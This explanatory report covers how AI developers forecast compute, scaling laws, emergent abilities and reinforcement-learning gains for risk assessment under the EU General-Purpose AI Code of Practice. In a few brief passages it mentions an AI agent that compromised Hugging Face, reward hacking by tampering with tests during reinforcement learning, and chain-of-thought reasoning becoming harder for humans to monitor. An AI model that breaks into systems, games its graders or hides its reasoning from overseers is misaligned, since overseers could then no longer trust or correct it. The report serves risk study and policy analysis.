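# Forecasting AI's external context for risk assessment: scaling laws, architectures, compute, data and energy

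## What must a developer know about the world outside its model?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned, mostly from enormous amounts of text, to do many kinds of tasks, from answering questions to writing and running software. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a developer tries to find out what serious harm it could contribute to, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Much of this risk assessment consists of testing the model itself. The rest requires forecasting the world the model will enter: how much computing power developers and users will have, how efficiently they will use it, whether training data and electricity will keep up with demand, and what other companies' models will be able to do by then.

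The forecasts matter because risk assessments go out of date. Suppose a company tests a model in January and finds that it cannot break into a protected computer network without expert help. By July, a hobbyist may have written better software for running the model as an agent (a program that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision), so that it keeps notes, calls a vulnerability scanner and starts again after a failure. Another company may have learned to train an equally capable model for a tenth of the money. If it sells access without safeguards, the first company's filters would protect the public less than its assessment assumed. Or a rival may have published a stronger model for anyone to download. In any of these cases, the company can no longer rely on the conclusion it drew from its January tests, even though the results are still accurate.

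The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document from July 2025 that helps companies comply with the EU's 2024 AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most capable models, a company that has signed must revise its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives examples of such grounds, including new tools, more computing power at the time of use, and a serious incident with a similar model. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes an incident that might qualify, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. A competitor with a similar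 model could have had grounds to revise its report even though its own model had not changed.

Outside events can also reduce a company's duties. The chapter's commitment to guard models against theft does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. The commitment can therefore stop applying to a company's model when a rival releases a more capable open-weight one.

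### The quantities in the forecasts

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. A straight line fitted to points on a graph has two, its slope and its height, and adjusting them brings the line closer to the points. A large language model has billions, and "model size" means the number of parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters would fill 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. That fits on an ordinary external drive, which is why theft and free downloads are practical concerns.

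A token is the unit of text that a model processes and generates. It is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to make the right tokens more probable. A pre-trained model given "The Danube flows into the Black" will assign a high probability to "Sea". If the imaginary model trains on 10 trillion tokens, that is equivalent to about 83 million such novels.

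Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as writing a program, automatic tests score the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. A fine-tuning dataset can be tiny compared with the pre-training text and still greatly change how the model behaves. For example, 50,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each total 50 million tokens, or 1/200,000 of the pre-training text.

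Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.2 is one FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, with about two used to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For the imaginary model, this gives 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 190 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would take about a week, if they all ran at full speed without a pause. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, so doubling the training text would put this model above the threshold.

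Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model. Here the rule of thumb is two FLOP per parameter per token (both rules assume a model that uses all its parameters for every token). The imaginary model uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about fifty times as much compute, and the answer may be much better even though the model's parameters haven't changed since release.

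Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress since some reference date. Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that reaches the same performance with less compute. If researchers find methods that need only a third as much compute, the run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP counts as 1.8 × 10^25 effective FLOP relative to the old methods. The legal threshold counts physical operations, so the model would stay below it while performing like one that would have crossed it with the old methods.

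### What the Code of Practice asks

The AI Act's special duties concern "systemic risk", roughly risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the EU market. The Code names four such risks that every company that signs it must examine for each model it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company works out how each harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the harm's probability and severity, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It sends a Framework describing its general method and a Model Report with its findings on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

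Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather "model-independent information", the Code's term for information that is not tied to one model and can inform the risk assessment of several. It suggests eight methods. Seven are ordinary desk research and interviewing: web searches, literature reviews, analyses of competing models, reviews of training data, studies of past incidents, expert panels and consultations with lay people. The eighth is "forecasting of general trends", and the Code mentions forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, compute use, data availability and energy use. Signatories must use what they learn when they list the risks to consider, design tests and estimate harm. For instance, a signatory that expects users to be able to afford ten times more inference compute soon has reason to test its model with ten times the usual amount.

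Measure 7.5 requires the Model Report to contain the information that the AI Office needs to understand whether the developer's own model materially alters the "systemic risk landscape". One of the Code's examples is a description of scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving capabilities. The glossary defines a scaling law as a systematic relationship between performance and some variable in the development or use of AI, such as size, or the time, data or compute used in training or inference. For example, a company that finds that longer reinforcement learning steadily improves skill at hacking has learned something about its competitors' next models as well as its own.

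The other examples follow the same logic:

- A novel architecture (the arrangement of calculations that turns a model's input into its output) belongs in the report if it materially improves computational efficiency or capability.
- So does information about how well safeguards work. The Code's illustration is a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, that has become harder for humans to read. Anyone who monitors a model by reading that text then loses some of their view.
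- Training techniques may make distributed training, which spreads one run over separate sites, materially easier or more efficient. A group without a giant data centre could then train a large model, and the authorities might find it harder to notice.

A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report needs to include only the reasons for going ahead and the information under Measure 7.5.

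Under Measure 4.1, a signatory sets systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. Its Framework specifies the safeguards for each tier. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. On an imaginary scale for cyber offence, a low tier might be "finds known weaknesses" and a high one "breaks into a well-defended network unaided". Under Measure 1.1, the signatory must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made with other developers, but the signatory has to give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. An industry-wide forecast can inform the estimate but can't settle it, because a company that adds compute faster than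 its competitors may reach the next tier sooner.

Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment and changes after it. A signatory has to consider that the risk may grow, for example because capabilities improve after the tests. It also has to consider that elicitation may have failed to draw out the model's full capability, that similar assessments may have been inaccurate, and that safeguards may fail or users may get around them. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but sets no formula or minimum size.

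### Examples and duties

The items listed in Measures 3.1 and 7.5 are examples. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather relevant information, in the breadth and depth appropriate for the risk, and introduces its methods with "such as". Measure 7.5 introduces its items with "Examples of such information are". Neither list uses "including", which the glossary defines as marking a compulsory minimum. A signatory therefore does not breach Measure 3.1 solely because it has never forecast energy use.

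A signatory still needs forecasts. Any company that has set tiers must make the estimate of dates in Measure 1.1, and that estimate seems hard to justify without some view of future compute and algorithms. The safety margin has to allow for later changes. The Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the case for the model's safety would no longer hold, and outline how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months. The Framework review, due at least every 12 months, must cover how the company expects to build and release models over the following year. According to one of the chapter's recitals (its introductory statements of purpose), identifying systemic risks should involve extrapolating current adoption rates and research trajectories. The fairest reading is probably that the company chooses which trends to forecast and must be able to defend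 that choice for each risk. For instance, electricity supply may hardly matter to the risk of manipulation next spring, while a fall in training costs could matter a lot to the risk from biological weapons.

Summaries of the Code can blur the difference between what a company learns from the world and what it tells the regulator. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, writing just after the Code was published, said a risk assessment has to factor in four "external developments": scaling laws, novel architectures, forecasts of trends such as compute and energy use, and expert and lay opinion on AI's impact. Scaling laws and architectures come from Measure 7.5, where they are things a developer might report about its own model. The forecasts and opinions come from Measure 3.1, where they are possible research methods. Merging the two lists also turns examples into requirements. The firm is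 right that nobody should assess a model in isolation, but it is less reliable on details. It says the Framework reaches regulators up to two weeks after a model goes on the market, whereas the Code calls for the Framework to be confirmed at least two weeks before and sent to the AI Office within five business days of confirmation.

Next to "scaling laws", the firm also wrote in brackets "are bigger models safer?" The Code does not address this question. It defines a scaling law as a relationship between inputs and performance, and a model that performs better at chemistry may be more dangerous for that reason. The closest concept in the Code is the "similarly safe or safer model", a status that reduces some duties and depends on comparison with a model already judged acceptable, with no mention of size. The firm's question is still a good one, because a company that assumed bigger models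 were safer might test them less carefully.

### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the AI Act by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (September 2026 version) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed by late July 2026, according to Soares. The list has not grown since the start, as Kroet (2025) reported some 26 companies among the first to sign. The Safety and Security chapter may have no practical effect for many signatories, since it applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who chaired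 its drafting assumed that 5 to 15 developers would fall under those rules.

The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for companies that have signed the Code on whether they adhere to it. Accounts differ on how much legal protection adherence gives. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that it brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take it as demonstrating compliance with the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of October 2026, says that only harmonised standards (technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request) bring this presumption, and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Parliament's account is later and more specific. On that reading, a signatory that follows the Code closely has a recognised way of showing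 compliance, but not the legal presumption.

The Act binds developers whether or not they signed the Code of Practice. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts a year later, in August 2027 (European Office of Cyprus, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). Because the Commission enforces the Act, a company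 that skipped the research in Measure 3.1 would have to answer for whether it had still assessed and mitigated its systemic risks, as Article 55 requires.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq lists the safety topics as model safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release, but does not list forecasts. By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many safety incidents had happened and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about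 reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, a concern close to Measure 7.5's example of reasoning that humans find harder to read.

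## How far do scaling laws predict what the next model can do?

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so its researchers first train many small models, measure how performance changes with size and data, and extend the curve to the planned model. This curve, called a scaling law, forecasts quite accurately how well the large model will predict text. But a risk assessor wants to know what tasks the model will be able to perform, such as whether it could break into a hospital's network. There is much weaker evidence that these abilities can be forecast from how well the model predicts text.

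### From compute to loss

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "Sea" a probability of 90% after "The Danube flows into the Black", the loss on that token is 0.11. At 10% it would be 2.3. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better.

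In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from as few as 768 parameters to as many as 1.5 billion. They found that loss follows a power law, meaning each doubling of an input lowers the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters lowered it by 5%, provided there was enough data. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the model's shape (many thin layers or a few wide ones) hardly mattered. They concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much text.

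This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, most of them larger than Kaplan's, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of the disagreement to the schedule on which developers gradually shrink the adjustments they make to the parameters during training. This schedule should match the length of the run, but Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models. Their short runs therefore performed worse than they could have, which made extra data look less useful.

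Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about the same compute for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test. The earlier curve was precise, but it misled the builders of the largest models because the small experiments behind it differed from the large runs in a way nobody had noticed.

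Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pre-training.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an ideal predictor, since nobody can fully predict what people write.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this penalty is, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
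- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training text, with B and β playing the same roles.

Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to finished training runs. The values depend on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so they don't apply to another company's training.

The formula needs to be combined with the previous section's rule of thumb for training compute, C = 6ND, where C is measured in FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues derived this rule by counting a model's multiplications and additions. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in more detail for six models, the rule was never off by more than about 10%.

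### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues published the coefficients E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or 0.0835, and the data penalty is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.1632. Adding both penalties to E gives a loss of 1.937.

Chinchilla's training compute was 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. To use ten times as much compute while scaling parameters and tokens equally, a developer multiplies each by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which gives 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties for limited parameters and limited data shrink to 0.0564 and 0.1182, and the predicted loss falls to 1.865.

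Ten times the compute has lowered the loss by 0.072, or less than 4%. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token has risen from 14.4% to 15.5%. But small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. The same formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.993, which is only 0.057 above Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a benchmark (standard test) of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher got 60.0% right and Chinchilla got 67.6%. Chinchilla's score was already above 63.4%, the average prediction of 73 competitive human forecasters for the best model of June 2023.

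The formula has no term for individual skills. Between Gopher and Chinchilla, the share of right answers rose from 65% to 76% in computer security and fell from 37% to 32% in college mathematics. Nobody could have predicted either change from the loss, which is an average over all the text, from recipes to software. If one token in 10,000 comes from writing about how to exploit software, and a new model's loss on those tokens falls by 1.0, that lowers its overall loss by only 0.0001. A large gain in hacking knowledge could therefore go unnoticed in the overall loss, which is the quantity scaling laws predict best.

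### How solid is the formula?

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. The published coefficients fitted these points badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues also later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The early stop produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

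The error shows up in the worked example. When a compute budget is divided optimally, shifting a little compute from parameters to data should leave the loss unchanged, which requires αA/N^α to equal βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, the published coefficients give 0.028 and 0.046, so by that fit the model should have been smaller and trained on more text, with about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. The coefficients that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated give about 0.028 for both terms and a best ratio of around 20, which agrees with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

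The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla and 1.921 with ten times the compute. The predicted improvement is therefore 0.053 instead of 0.072, about a quarter smaller. A long-range forecast based on the published numbers would have overestimated how much additional compute would reduce loss.

The main advice has held up better than the coefficients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the inputs to the analysis in several ways and found that the advice still held. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant as compute grows because α and β are almost equal, but it varies with the training text and the estimation method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that for Gopher's budget, Hoffmann's methods gave an optimum of 40 billion parameters with one dataset and method, and 73 billion with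 another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 only minimises loss for a given training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less.

Scaling-law forecasts tend to become less accurate further from the data used to fit them. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas on runs left out of the fitting. On one large collection of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. A developer can probably trust its forecast of loss for a run ten times larger that uses the same data and methods, but a forecast for a run a thousand times larger, or for a competitor with unknown data and methods, deserves much less trust.

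### From loss to tasks

Many tests give credit only for complete success. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the task 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step, it completes the task 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden jump in the test score.

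*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such leaps. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) scored close to zero until the one with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Another test, Word in Context, requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and about eight times the compute, then succeeded. Assessors therefore can't assume that a plausible technical explanation for a model's failure will hold for a larger model.

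*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, attributes many of these leaps to how researchers score the tests. A metric that gives credit for partly correct answers often shows smooth progress where an all-or-nothing metric shows a leap. Small tests have a similar effect, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on 100 questions, just like a model that can't do the task at all.

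Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks from their collection, they found that the loss on the right answers was already improving in small models whose visible scores were still near chance. They didn't think this settled the matter, because leaps also occur on tests where the model picks a category and no answer can be partly correct. They also couldn't tell from the loss at what model size the visible score would rise sharply. Later researchers have also found tasks that stay "stubbornly emergent" under other metrics.

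The dispute matters less for risk assessment than it might seem, because harm is often all-or-nothing. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps of a break-in usually gets nothing, so harm can leap suddenly even if every underlying skill improves smoothly. The critics' argument is most useful for designing tests, because an assessor who records how many steps a model completes may see the leap coming. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a warning by Ganguli and colleagues that such surprises are a problem for governance, especially if the surprising ability is something like deception.

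Even ordinary multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks to find where in the scoring of each question predictability is lost. The scoring starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. In one science benchmark that they use as an illustration, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step compares the right answer with the wrong answers on offer, and after it only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The last step awards a point if the right answer has the highest probability, and it weakened the relationship further.

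Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a larger model raises the right answer's probability from 2% to 4%, but raises a tempting wrong answer's from 1% to 5%, it misses a question that the smaller model got right. To forecast the score, a researcher would therefore have to forecast the probability of each wrong answer too. Finer scoring doesn't fully solve this, because the wrong answers affect the result before the final scoring step.

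*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often task scores can be forecast from loss. Of 46 tasks taken from an earlier study, 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement. The other 28 included tasks where larger models did worse, scores rose and then fell, scores improved suddenly, or there was no trend or too much noise to see one. Lourie and colleagues also found that conclusions depended on the experimental set-up. On a common-sense quiz, scores went up and down in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages sometimes changed which training dataset performed better.

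The 39% figure comes from one study's tasks and models, so it shouldn't be read as a success rate for all forecasts. Some of the apparent failures may reflect a narrow range of models. One task seemed to have no trend until the researchers looked at models with a wider range of losses. Averages over dozens of tasks are also much easier to forecast than single tasks. This helps someone predicting general usefulness, but someone assessing cyber risk needs forecasts for a few specific tasks.

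### Forecasting from benchmarks and release dates

Another approach is to look for patterns in the benchmark results of existing models, without using the loss. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) called these patterns observational scaling laws. They found the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. It accounted for about 80% of the variation, so it works as a rough measure of general ability. They then used an S-shaped curve to link general ability to the score on a given benchmark, which changes little near zero, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near the maximum.

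The method requires no training runs and can combine models from many companies, but it has two limits. A forecaster has to test some models from a new family before placing the family on the scale. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) also notes that the method tracks each benchmark separately, so it can't show how abilities affect one another. That matters because an attack on a network might require programming, planning and persistence together.

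Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, adapted the idea to the best models available at any given time. They first fit a straight line to predict a model's general ability from its release date, then an S-curve to predict its benchmark score from that ability. They tried two measures of general ability: Ruan's, which they call PC-1, and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also compared these two-step forecasts with direct ones, and release date with training compute as the input.

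They backtested all six combinations on 38 models and six benchmarks, using only older data to forecast results that were already known. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for leading models, in percentage points.

| Forecast from | Directly to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

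The best forecasts started from the release date. This makes sense because release dates reflect better methods as well as more compute, while FLOP counts reflect only compute. But even these forecasts were typically off by eight points. The backtest also used short periods, some of only two months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

In early 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast how AI agents would score on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, Cybench consists of cybersecurity exercises, and RE-Bench tests AI research engineering. A score of 1 on RE-Bench equals a human expert baseline.

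| Benchmark | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best public set-up | Strong performance expected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best public set-up. With a simple set-up, the forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified is January 2028 instead of March 2026. The gap reflects differences in elicitation, since the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. Testing a model with basic tools could therefore cause a larger error than the forecasting method does.

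The SWE-bench forecast has become hard to judge because the benchmark has lost credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about one in six across the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model could therefore lose points for correct solutions and gain them by reproducing memorized answers, so a score near 87% or 90% is weak evidence of whether the forecast was right about skill.

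Recent progress also casts doubt on forecasts that assume ability rises in a straight line over time. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they had fitted them almost entirely to models from before the shift to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common scale of ability, notes that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A straight line fitted mostly to older models would therefore probably have underestimated newer ones.

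### Forecasting dangerous capabilities

Few researchers have tried to forecast dangerous capabilities directly. The most obvious measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model's help than without it. Measuring it requires experiments with human participants, which can take months, and by then a newer model may be out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on public benchmarks, with weights fitted to experiments on older models. The weights would differ by risk, since a benchmark that helps predict uplift in biology may be irrelevant to hacking. The proposal is sensible but still needs testing. With only a handful of past experiments, there would be too little data to fit many weights, and a benchmark on which every model already scores near 100% can't be used to predict differences in uplift.

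The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on the task of interest. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would, and the size of the shift helps to predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning. Their method could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times more compute. This could be useful to a company that has a series of small models and a specific danger in mind. But that range is too short for cases like Word in Context, where the ability appeared only at about eight times GPT-3's compute.

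Forecasts can also cover the same model under heavier use. If a harmful request succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and attempts are independent, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of seeing a success. If users make a million attempts, at least one success is almost certain. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) study how to predict the results of very many attempts from a small sample. They found that the standard methods have statistical faults, which cause the largest errors when data is scarce, and they offer a more reliable method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports similar work by Jones and colleagues on rare behaviours, such as helping with the synthesis of dangerous chemicals. For many assessors this may be the most practical kind of forecast, because the model already exists and they can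 collect more data if the estimate is too uncertain.

### What an assessor can infer

A developer that scales up a familiar method can reasonably expect its next model to have a lower loss and to do better on average across a broad set of tasks. It can also check the finished model against the forecast. If the loss is clearly lower than predicted, the data or the method may have improved more than anyone realised, or some of the test text may have leaked into training. Either way, the developer has a reason to distrust conclusions carried over from the previous model.

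Task forecasts can help a company decide what to test first and when. It could measure its earlier models on the steps of a cyberattack, check whether the older results would have predicted the newer ones, and only then extend the trend. It should also allow for the forecast's likely error. Suppose the company's next systemic risk tier begins at 50% on some benchmark and the forecast for its new model is 45%. If such forecasts are typically off by eight points, the model could easily score above or below 50%, so the company would be wise to prepare the higher tier's safeguards before training ends.

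Relying on a low forecast is much riskier. It doesn't justify skipping a test, because the tasks that matter most for safety may be among those that scale irregularly. The assessor has to test the finished model on specific dangerous tasks, giving it good tools and repeated attempts. The tests should come after post-training and allow plenty of inference compute, because the formula for loss covers only pre-training.

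Propensity, or what a model tends to do, also needs its own tests. When Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 unprompted passages from Chinchilla, an automatic classifier gave them an average toxicity score of 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher. Chinchilla was clearly better at predicting text, but the researchers could infer almost nothing from that about how toxic its own writing would be.

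## What changes when capability comes from reinforcement learning and longer inference?

The scaling laws in the previous section describe pre-training. Since 2024, developers have also gained much of their models' new ability by training them with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, and by letting the finished models use more compute on each task. A company that had discovered this privately would have had a clear example of what Measure 7.5 covers, a scaling law that suggests a new way of improving capabilities.

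When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The score rose from about 33% to 66% with roughly 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning, and from about 20% to 80% with roughly 100 times more compute for answering. As Epoch AI points out in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, so outsiders could see that both methods worked but not how much compute they used in absolute terms.

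### How a model learns from checkable tasks

The developer starts with a pre-trained model and a collection of tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with known answers or faulty programs with tests. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The model attempts each task several times. It chooses tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A grader scores each attempt, for example 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one.
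3. The training software compares each score with the average for that task. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below.
4. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

The model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, because every attempt earns the average score. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

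*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Xiaomi, shows how large this cycle has become. In each round the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, and attempts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. For the larger of the two models, generating the attempts took 43.8% of the cost, adjusting the parameters 43.5% and grading 12.7%. Grading is expensive because Xiaomi uses AI agents to compare successful attempts, so that a clean solution scores higher than a clumsy one. Xiaomi also had to build several defences against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests.

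Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an exploit works. Xiaomi included cybersecurity tasks in its training, and both models' scores on Xiaomi's own cyber benchmark rose during the run. Automatic checks are harder to write for a manipulative conversation or a new pathogen, so reinforcement learning will probably raise the four risks named in the Code of Practice at different speeds.

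### How predictable are the gains?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

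R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the success rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours, the success rate is 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 20,000 and 56.4% after 50,000. Doubling the compute to 100,000 GPU-hours adds only 1.7 percentage points.

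Khatri and colleagues tested the formula on one very long run. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the model's performance stayed close to it up to 100,000. This is encouraging, but the forecast covers only one doubling of compute, far less than pre-training forecasts cover, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

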